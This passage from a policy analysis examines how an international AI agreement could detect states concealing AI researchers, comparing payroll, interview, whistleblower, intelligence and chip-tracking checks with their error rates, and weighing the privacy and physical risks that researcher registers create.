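Clerical errors have the opposite effect. If different spellings of names cause the verifier to miss 5 per cent of the true matches, the overlap falls to 3,420 and the estimate rises by almost 600 people who don't exist. Chance alone would usually move the estimate by no more than about 150 in either direction. A verifier could reasonably use the result to decide which employers or regions to look at more closely, but not to accuse a state of hiding 1,700 people.

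### How many false alarms?

Checks on individuals have a different problem because honest researchers greatly outnumber hidden ones. Suppose that 300 of a country's 20,000 researchers are working in secret, and that a check flags 90 per cent of them and 2 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 270 hidden researchers and 394 of the 19,700 honest ones. Most of the people flagged would be innocent, and 30 hidden researchers would still be missed.

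A smaller project makes this much worse. With 30 hidden researchers, the same check would give 27 true flags and 399 false ones, so only about one flag in 16 would be right.

Real checks may also be less accurate than this. Scher includes polygraphs among his 28 possible mechanisms but notes that scientists have not established their reliability for screening, even though the CIA and the National Security Agency require them for all staff. If a polygraph caught 80 per cent of the 300 and wrongly flagged 16 per cent of the others, it would produce 240 true flags and 3,152 false ones. Scher suggests that even a weak signal could prompt further investigation, which seems reasonable for a handful of officials but not for a whole profession.

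Combining checks helps if they fail for different reasons. Suppose the verifier applies a second check, equally accurate and unrelated to the first, to the 664 people the first one flagged. The second check would flag 243 of the 300 hidden researchers and about eight honest ones. Together, the two checks would miss the other 57 hidden researchers.

The checks will often be related. A researcher on long parental leave, for example, may stop publishing, disappear from the door-entry records and change her payroll status. If half of the 394 honest people had an explanation like this and the second check flagged all of them, about 200 false flags would remain instead of eight. A second payroll record would therefore add less than a different kind of evidence, such as interviews with colleagues.

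Investigating the 664 flags, at three working days each, would also occupy about nine inspectors for a year. The investigation could harm the 394 honest researchers, especially in a country where contact with foreign inspectors draws suspicion.

### Interviewing the right people

The next step is to interview the people the checks have flagged. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the facilities they visit. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) say interviews should happen on neutral ground with guarantees of safety, and they think a programme could be ready in less than a year. Scher suggests that a researcher's own government might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, though this would put an official of the suspected state in the room.

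The verifier has to know that it has the right person before an interview can be useful. Asked for the team behind a training run, a state might send its most loyal employees, or people who never worked on it. It would help to test each person's public record and knowledge of the job, and to check the size of the team, as Baker and colleagues propose. For example, someone who says she managed a large training run should be able to describe what went wrong and how the team restarted it.

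These tests are better at finding impostors than at finding people left off the list. If 40 genuine engineers pass, the verifier still doesn't know whether there are others. The comparison with normal staffing might reveal a shortage, but team sizes vary so much that a few missing people wouldn't stand out. Baker and colleagues add that members of an incomplete group could report the deception themselves.

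The verifier could also ask each person she interviews whom they work with. Suppose that each of the 30 hidden people across the road works regularly with four of the 400 declared researchers, and that the verifier interviews 100 of the 400 at random. Each hidden person then has about a 68 per cent chance of having at least one of those four colleagues interviewed. On average, the verifier would interview at least one colleague of about 20 of the 30. The colleagues might lie, but they would all have to leave out the same names, and the state couldn't know in advance which colleagues to prepare.

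Later cross-checks wouldn't catch the 80 people in an unknown building if none of them works with anyone on the list. They would work poorly for a military unit, since the state could refuse access on security grounds.

### Whistleblowers and intelligence

Payroll checks and interviews start from a name or place the verifier already knows, but a whistleblower or spy can reveal a project the verifier had no reason to suspect. This is probably why Scher concludes that whistleblowers and intelligence gathering "would likely be the most effective methods for detecting covert projects".

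They may be the most effective methods available, but they may still fail more often than not. Under the simple leak model, the verifier has an even chance of hearing about a team of 150 within three years only if about one member in 650 talks each year. A whistleblower programme would have to raise the leak rate to more than six times Grimes's FBI rate, or more than 370 times his PRISM rate, to reach that level.

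Paying whistleblowers might help. The SEC, the American financial regulator, gives them 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects with their help, and Scher puts the total awarded since 2010 at more than $2 billion. An international verifier would collect no fines from a state's secret project, so governments would have to fund the rewards in advance. Rewards also encourage false accusations, so Baker and colleagues would pay only when the verifier can independently confirm an allegation.

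Some people might come forward without a reward. Scher and colleagues point out that researchers on a secret project may fear what they are building. This motive would be weaker if managers chose staff for loyalty, or among researchers who think a rival state is cheating too.

A willing whistleblower also needs a safe way to report. Ordinary encryption protects a message in transit, but it doesn't help someone whose employer has a camera behind her or has tampered with her computer. The scheme in which employees regularly visit a building that the verifier controls is meant to address this. Baker and colleagues add that every visit should last equally long, so that nobody can tell from its length who reported something. These visits would be difficult to arrange for large suppliers such as the chipmaker TSMC and Amazon's cloud business, which have around 100,000 employees each. Most of those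 employees would have to use anonymous online channels instead, which may be safe enough for people whom nobody is watching closely.

Intelligence services can investigate without the suspected state's permission. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, the technical body has no spies and relies on member states for intelligence. Those states already have strong reasons to watch one another. Smaller states would have to rely on larger ones. Baker and colleagues suggest that a third country could trust the United States to catch China cheating, and China to catch the United States, because each has an interest in catching the other. That country would have less reason for confidence if both were cheating, or if the accuser had an interest in exaggerating.

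These services would have less to observe in AI research than in a nuclear programme, since, as Scher notes, only chips and data centres have much of a physical footprint. He suggests sting operations, in which agents pretend to recruit for a secret project and see who accepts. This might catch researchers tempted to join a private venture. It would be much less useful against a state project, because the recruits would probably hear about the job from an official they already knew.

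A project's results could also reveal it. Scher and Thiergart expect that outsiders could estimate the capability of a country's AI systems from the systems' effects on its economy or armed forces. They say that use in cyber operations and further AI development would be harder to see. A state trying to hide a project would have good reason to limit itself to those two uses.

### Chips and purchases

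A secret team would still need chips to train a large model, even if its members never published, travelled or talked. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for hidden data centres, because developers can spread a training run over many sites, while the chips come from a narrow supply chain. The verifier would take the chips whose location it knows and compare the computing they could have done with the work their owner reports. A large unexplained gap could indicate a secret training run.

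Financial records offer a rougher check. Auditors can see whether an organisation's income and spending add up, and Baker and colleagues suggest also asking whether its stated activities make sense. Their example of a doubtful claim is an AI company saying it spent $1 billion of computing on weather simulations. The invented weather institute, with its 80 graduates, could more easily explain using some chips, but it would have trouble explaining thousands.

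Foreign makers of chips, cooling equipment and other specialised parts could confirm or contradict an organisation's accounts. Baker and colleagues regard audits and supplier records as supplements, because a determined state could evade each of them. But evading them may involve more people. For example, a state that hid its data centre under water might have to hire one of the few companies that have built there, whose staff would then know about it.

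A covert team might develop a new method on a small secret cluster and then want to use it on a much larger one. If the agreement covers all the large clusters, inspectors could review the code of training runs there for methods that nobody has declared or published. Scher considers this check especially valuable. It would not catch a state whose secret cluster was large enough for the whole project.

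All these checks detect projects rather than the people working on them. But once the verifier knows about an undeclared training run, it can ask who had accounts on the machines and who wrote the code. Experiments that fit on eight chips would probably escape all these checks, whichever route the state used to hide the researchers.

### The five routes compared

The ratings below are editorial judgements, since nobody has tried these checks on AI researchers. They assume a secret team of about 100 people working for three years, a state that cooperates only as far as the agreement requires, and an agreement that already tracks most AI chips. "Likely" means the check would expose the project more often than not, "possible" means it would have a smaller but real chance, and "unlikely" means the verifier shouldn't count on it. The table omits bunching and paired declarations because each suits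 only one of the routes.

| Check | Who controls the record? | Military or intelligence posts | Universities and cover companies | Foreign contractors and dual nationals | Divided work | Hiring before the project begins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll and social insurance | The declaring state, except for pay and tax records abroad | Unlikely: the new salary is secret, and only the departure shows | Possible: a firm may employ too many specialists, but a professor's pay looks normal | Possible: the country where they live may tax them | Unlikely: pay doesn't show how people spend their hours | Possible: old payrolls show who moved before the first declaration |
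| Visas and travel | Each country keeps its own files | Unlikely: staff can stay at home | Unlikely: academic and business trips look normal | Possible: work visas name an employer, but remote staff need none | Unlikely: nobody's travel has to change | Unlikely: local recruits need no visas |
| Papers and lecture lists | Mostly journals, universities and readers, many of them abroad | Possible: well-known people stop publishing and teaching | Possible: papers may resemble secret work, as in Iran, but the teaching is real | Possible: papers may link an author to the firm | Unlikely: everyone keeps a visible job | Possible: old papers name the veterans but not the new graduates |
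| Interviews | The declaring state controls access to people on its territory | Unlikely: the state can refuse on security grounds | Possible: colleagues and students may contradict the cover story | Possible: another government can give access | Possible: staff may describe tasks missing from the declaration | Possible: former colleagues remember who left |
| Whistleblowers | Nobody, though the state can watch and threaten staff | Unlikely: the group is small, vetted and closely watched | Possible: more outsiders see the work | Possible: they can report from abroad | Possible: the team is two or three times as large, but many may not know its purpose | Possible: but there is nothing to report until covered work starts |
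| Intelligence | Other states | Possible: rivals already spy on these bodies but may keep quiet about what they find | Possible: it may take a senior defector, as with Biopreparat | Likely: pay and messages cross borders for years, where several services can intercept them | Possible: more people have to communicate | Unlikely at first: the early work is legal and looks ordinary |
| Chips and purchases | The declaring state for its own data centres; foreign suppliers for many orders | Possible: large orders show, but inspectors may not get onto the base | Likely for large training runs: few such bodies could explain the cost | Likely for large training runs: the chips show wherever the staff live | Likely for large training runs: dividing the staff doesn't reduce the computing | Likely for large training runs, but only after they start |

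## How could the rules close these routes, and what would that cost?

Most of the checks would probably fail to reveal researchers in military and intelligence posts, largely because the state could refuse access. Negotiators could write stricter rules for those posts and add rules that make the other four routes harder to use. But honest states would also have to reveal more, which would be a drawback even if nobody cheated.

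### Covering soldiers and intelligence staff

The simplest change would be to require the state to list everyone who does covered work, whoever employs them. The 60 researchers who moved to an army signals unit would then have to stay on the list. The verifier would still need to find one of them, but it could then show a breach without interpreting an exemption.

Major military powers would probably refuse to give such names to a rival. They might agree to report only numbers, as CFE-1A required for internal security troops, or to hand over a sealed list. Harack and colleagues describe cryptographic escrow, in which a state commits to a piece of information now and reveals it later.

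For a list of people, the state would add a long random number to each entry and put the result through a hash function, which turns any text into a short string that nobody can feasibly reverse. The verifier would receive only the strings. If it later learned that a Dr T. had joined the signals unit, it could ask the state to reveal her entry and its random number. The verifier would then hash them together and check that the result matched a string it already held, so the state couldn't add Dr T. after hearing the question. Without the random numbers, the verifier could hash the name of every known researcher and look for matches.

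Asking about Dr T. would show the state that somebody had noticed her, which might expose a spy. Harack and colleagues suggest that the delay before disclosure could start long and shorten as trust grows. With a five-year delay, a three-year project would be over before anyone opened the list, though officials who had sealed a false list would know that it would eventually be opened.

Scher proposes a less burdensome measure, in which leaders publicly declare that secret frontier development is a serious offence even if a superior orders it. He cites a 1973 directive in which the CIA's director, James Schlesinger, told all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter. An order like this would give a soldier on a secret team a legal reason to speak up, but a government that wanted the project could privately tell him to ignore it.

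### Declaring whole teams and everyone with access to large clusters

To stop a state from dividing work among part-timers, the agreement could count a project's total labour. Suppose a state had to name everyone on any project that used the equivalent of more than ten full-time posts. The 250 people who each gave 40 per cent of their time would supply the equivalent of 100 posts, so the state would have to declare them all.

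The state might respond by splitting the project, on paper, into 11 smaller ones, each with no more than 24 people and so fewer than ten posts. The rule would therefore have to count projects that share code, chips or managers as one project. Scher suggests that high-risk organisations register their research plans in advance, which would give the verifier a list of projects to match with people. He expects this mainly to prevent accidental violations. It would also leave a cheat with fewer excuses, because failing to register would itself be a flagrant breach.

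Another rule could cover everyone who runs jobs on more than 1,000 chips or has someone else run them. It would apply to Dr M. whatever her job title, and to Professor K. if her experiments ran on a distant cluster. It would also apply to many people with no connection to frontier AI, such as climate scientists and drug designers. A cloud company with 50 customers of this size, each with 40 users, would add 2,000 people to the list.

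### Assigning people to states and correcting mistakes

Requiring every state with a link to a person to declare her would narrow the route through foreign contractors and dual nationals. But states would then have to make their citizens abroad report their jobs, which could endanger someone who left to escape her government.

An early look-back date would cover the 45 researchers who moved to a bank, but not the 80 graduates at the weather institute. To include the graduates, the agreement would have to cover people with the relevant training, which would make the list much longer.

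Honest states would also make mistakes. If a profession of 20,000 people gains 3,000 newcomers each year, and each is added to the list a month after joining, about 250 will be missing at any time. An agreement could let states correct such errors without penalty.

This would also make each remaining omission stronger evidence of concealment. Suppose a list leaves out 400 people by mistake and 30 on purpose, so about one omission in 14 is deliberate. If the state corrects 300 of the mistakes within 90 days, nearly one in four of the remaining omissions will be deliberate.

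A dishonest state could abuse the right to make corrections without penalty by leaving people out and adding them only when the verifier noticed. That right should therefore end for any person the verifier has already asked about. Under such a rule, the 80 or so names that Iraq added after inspectors complained about its short list might not have been exempt from penalty.

### Inspections at short notice

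The Chemical Weapons Convention allows short-notice challenge inspections at any facility in any member state, and the state has no right to refuse. A similar right under an AI agreement would make it harder to hide researchers in military units, universities and cover companies. Inspectors could enter the institute across the road before the state had time to move the thirty undeclared researchers. Scher expects inspectors to find useful records, because researchers benefit from writing down their ideas and experiments. He suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve each search.

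No state has used the right to a challenge inspection. The right may have deterred violations, or states may have thought it too embarrassing to accuse another government and find nothing. Harack and colleagues warn that a state might demand access to a site for reasons unrelated to the agreement. This would be a particular problem with AI research, because almost any office could plausibly house some.

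A yearly quota would limit such abuse, but states may not agree on the number. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a proposed ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept rather than technical estimates, according to an August 2026 article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine about national security. The two states also disagreed about other things, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the ones that needed inspections.

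Allowing seven inspections a year instead of three could matter a great deal in a search for a hidden team. Suppose a verifier equally suspects 50 buildings, one of which houses the team, and never inspects the same building twice. Over three years, it would have an 18 per cent chance of finding the team with three inspections a year and a 42 per cent chance with seven. Neither quota would help if the team were in a building the verifier did not suspect.

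### Comparing names without exchanging lists

A state may not want to show a rival its list of researchers, and the rival may not want to reveal which names its spies have collected. The two could still find out which names they have in common through a cryptographic method called private set intersection. One version works as follows:

1. States A and B write each person's name and date of birth in the same format and use a public formula to turn each entry into a number, *h*.
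2. A chooses a secret number, *a*. It raises each *h* on its list to the power *a*, divides by a large prime number that both states know, and keeps only the remainder. It sends these remainders to B.
3. B does the same with its own list and its own secret number, *b*, and sends the results to A.
4. B raises A's numbers to the power *b*, again keeping only the remainders, and returns them in the same order.
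5. A raises B's numbers to the power *a* in the same way and compares the two sets of results.

The method works because the order of the powers makes no difference:

(*h*^*a*)^*b* = (*h*^*b*)^*a*

Somebody on both lists therefore gets the same number twice. In this small example, the prime is 23, *a* is 3 and *b* is 5. Dr P. is on both lists, and Dr Q. is only on B's.

| Entry | *h* | After the first secret power | After both |
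|---|---|---|---|
| Dr P. on A's list | 4 | 18 | 3 |
| Dr P. on B's list | 4 | 12 | 3 |
| Dr Q. on B's list | 9 | 8 | 6 |

A can see that Dr P.'s two results match and that the 6 matches nothing on its own list. A could work out Dr Q.'s identity by trial and error with a prime as small as 23, but this wouldn't be feasible with a prime hundreds of digits long.

A learns which of its own people are also on B's list, and how long B's list is. If B shuffled A's numbers before returning them, A would learn only how many people matched. That would still be enough to estimate how many researchers a country has, as in the earlier example.

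Like that estimate, the method can't find anyone missing from both lists, and a different spelling of a name or a wrong date of birth would make one person look like two.

Either side could also cheat by choosing what to enter. A state could include a hidden researcher in the comparison but not in its declaration, so it would have to seal the declaration first and prove that it had used the same names in both. The rival could enter every AI researcher it had heard of to learn which of them the state considered important. Limiting the length of the lists would reduce this problem. To ask why 1,400 of its names were missing from the declaration, the verifier would have to reveal those names.

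### Why a state with no secret project might omit people

Governments may want to protect their researchers from foreign recruiters. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI experts in private firms now required to secure approval* reports that Meta has offered bonuses of $100 million to attract AI experts, and that one founder claimed to have received an offer of $1.25 billion over four years. Recruiters can already find famous researchers, but a declaration would also identify engineers who keep training runs working and never publish.

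Job titles and start dates can also reveal plans. If twelve speech specialists joined a company in the spring, its competitors might guess that it was building a voice product. The War on the Rocks article warns that analysts could combine hiring data with publications, satellite images and electricity use to work out a laboratory's schedule. They could also store the data and learn more from it later with better AI systems. To keep its plans secret, the company might leave the twelve specialists off the list it gives its government, and the government might not find out.

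The most serious reason is physical danger. TRT World's *Magnet bombs to missiles* lists six Iranian nuclear scientists who died in alleged Israeli assassinations between 2007 and 2020. Israel rarely confirms its part in such operations, and some reports blamed the first death on a gas leak. Three of the six taught at universities, so their names and workplaces would have been easy to find. The last to die was Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led the AMAD Plan.

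In June 2025 Israel killed many more. Its army said it had killed nine senior scientists, while Reuters counted at least 14, according to TRT World's *Who are the top Iranian military officials and nuclear scientists killed*. Avaz, citing *The Telegraph*, later reported that more than 30 researchers had been killed. The dead included Fereydoun Abbasi, a former head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, who had survived an assassination attempt in 2010.

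More scientists died after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. The two sides agreed in June to halt the fighting, according to Space War's *The Iranian leaders killed in Israeli-US war* (2026). *32-year-old Iranian scientist who was identified by DNA 10 days after martyrdom* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, names one of the dead scientists as Mahsa Taheri, who worked on missiles. Press TV's *National Elites Day* (2026) credits scientists and academics killed in the two wars with contributions to fields including AI, but that doesn't show that anyone attacked them for their AI work.

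Israel's army evidently didn't need a treaty declaration to find its targets in June 2025, which it said it had chosen from intelligence. But a declaration would give a hostile intelligence service names, workplaces and roles confirmed by the researchers' own government. A state might reasonably leave its ten most important researchers off the list to protect them. If a verifier then discovered them, they would look like the staff of a covert project.

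The killings could also make researchers less willing to talk to inspectors. Avaz reports that Iran hanged a nuclear scientist, Ruzbeh Vadi, on charges that he had passed on information that helped Israel kill his colleagues. A researcher who tells an inspector who she works with could put her colleagues or herself in danger.

### Travel limits on Chinese AI researchers

China has reportedly advised its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States. Timsina (2025), in *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the authorities feared they might reveal confidential information abroad, and that the United States might detain executives and use them as bargaining chips. The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission before leaving* lists the poaching of talent as another reason for the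 advice.

By May 2026 some researchers, founders and executives at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026) reports that the government extended the requirement in September to the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives. Both articles rely on unnamed sources, and neither establishes how many people the limits affect. The government has also openly introduced exit bans for people it considers a danger to industrial or technological security, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).

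The Straits Times' sources say that officials choose people for their importance to the country, not just for their seniority or employer. If so, China already has something like a roster of its most valuable AI researchers. A verifier would find it much more useful than a list of job titles, but China would be reluctant to share it for the same reasons it restricts these people's travel.

The limits would also obstruct some of the checks. A researcher who needs permission to leave can't easily attend a private interview in a neutral country, and an offer of asylum for a whistleblower's family is less useful if the family can't travel. Yet the limits would be weak evidence of cheating, because a government might impose them only to keep its staff.

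Such rules may drive away the people they are meant to keep. The Straits Times notes that engineers who want an international career may have to go abroad earlier. An internationally declared list could have a similar effect if young researchers expected it to bring surveillance or travel limits.

### A register in the hands of a repressive government

Scher warns that governments could misuse verification measures for political repression, excessive surveillance or the suppression of legitimate research. A register that recorded researchers' jobs, movements and foreign contacts would help a government watch any who criticised it. The government might even use the agreement as an excuse, claiming that another country had insisted on the monitoring.

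Negotiators could limit this harm by keeping home addresses and family details out of the register and by removing people some years after they leave the field. But removing them would conflict with a long look-back date, which requires the state to keep old names.

Whistleblower programmes carry less risk. Scher considers them minimally invasive, and they don't require a list of everyone in the profession. Baker and colleagues think better lie detectors might make interviews more reliable, but decline to recommend developing them because governments could abuse the technology.

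### Is it worth trying to monitor people at all?

Harack and colleagues think monitoring the relevant people is "likely infeasible" and would create serious strategic problems, so they concentrate on hardware. Baker and colleagues are more hopeful. Three of their six layers of verification depend largely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. They expect these to be fairly cheap and simple, and available at short notice. But they say the reliability of these methods is unclear, because it depends on how many accomplices a violator has, how loyal they are and how well they lie.

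Scher thinks whistleblower programmes and interviews would be straightforward to set up. But he is unsure how easily states could verify limits on AI research, and he considers secret data centres the hardest problem.

These three groups overlap. Scher is one of the many co-authors of the report by Harack and colleagues, and Miles Brundage contributed to both that report and the one by Baker and colleagues. The Harack report states that its authors don't necessarily agree with every claim in it.

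The two reports also address different questions. Harack and colleagues ask whether a state could prove that it controls everyone who matters, which would mean accounting for perhaps 20,000 people. Baker and colleagues ask whether a large group could break the rules without anyone giving it away, so one member who talks might be enough to expose it. Paying whistleblowers could therefore be worthwhile even if monitoring the whole profession is impossible.

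Timing is a reason to favour Baker and colleagues' position. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wrote in August 2026 that technologies for verifying AI chip use were still immature and that perhaps barely 50 people worldwide were working on them. If governments made a deal before the technology was ready, it expected intelligence agencies to play a large part in checking compliance. Its 23 recommendations include whistleblower protections and better intelligence on foreign computing, but not a register of researchers.

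The War on the Rocks article raises a problem that would remain even if the methods worked. It argues that each gain in assurance may expose something valuable, while attempts to protect secrets leave doubts that domestic opponents can use to demand more assurance. The article is about monitoring computing power, but the argument applies at least as well to people. Naming researchers in a declaration helps recruiters and assassins find them, but most of the cross-checks are useless without names.

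The article proposes designing monitoring to show whether the state is complying while revealing as little else as possible. The inspected state should also be able to check what the inspectors have kept. Sealed lists and private comparisons would give names some protection, but the verifier would still have to interview some of the people it identified.

Harack and colleagues are optimistic about inspections of data centres, because an inspector walking through one would see little except the building and hardware she had come to check. It would be much harder to limit what she learned from a researcher, who might reveal a company's methods while explaining that they complied with the rules.
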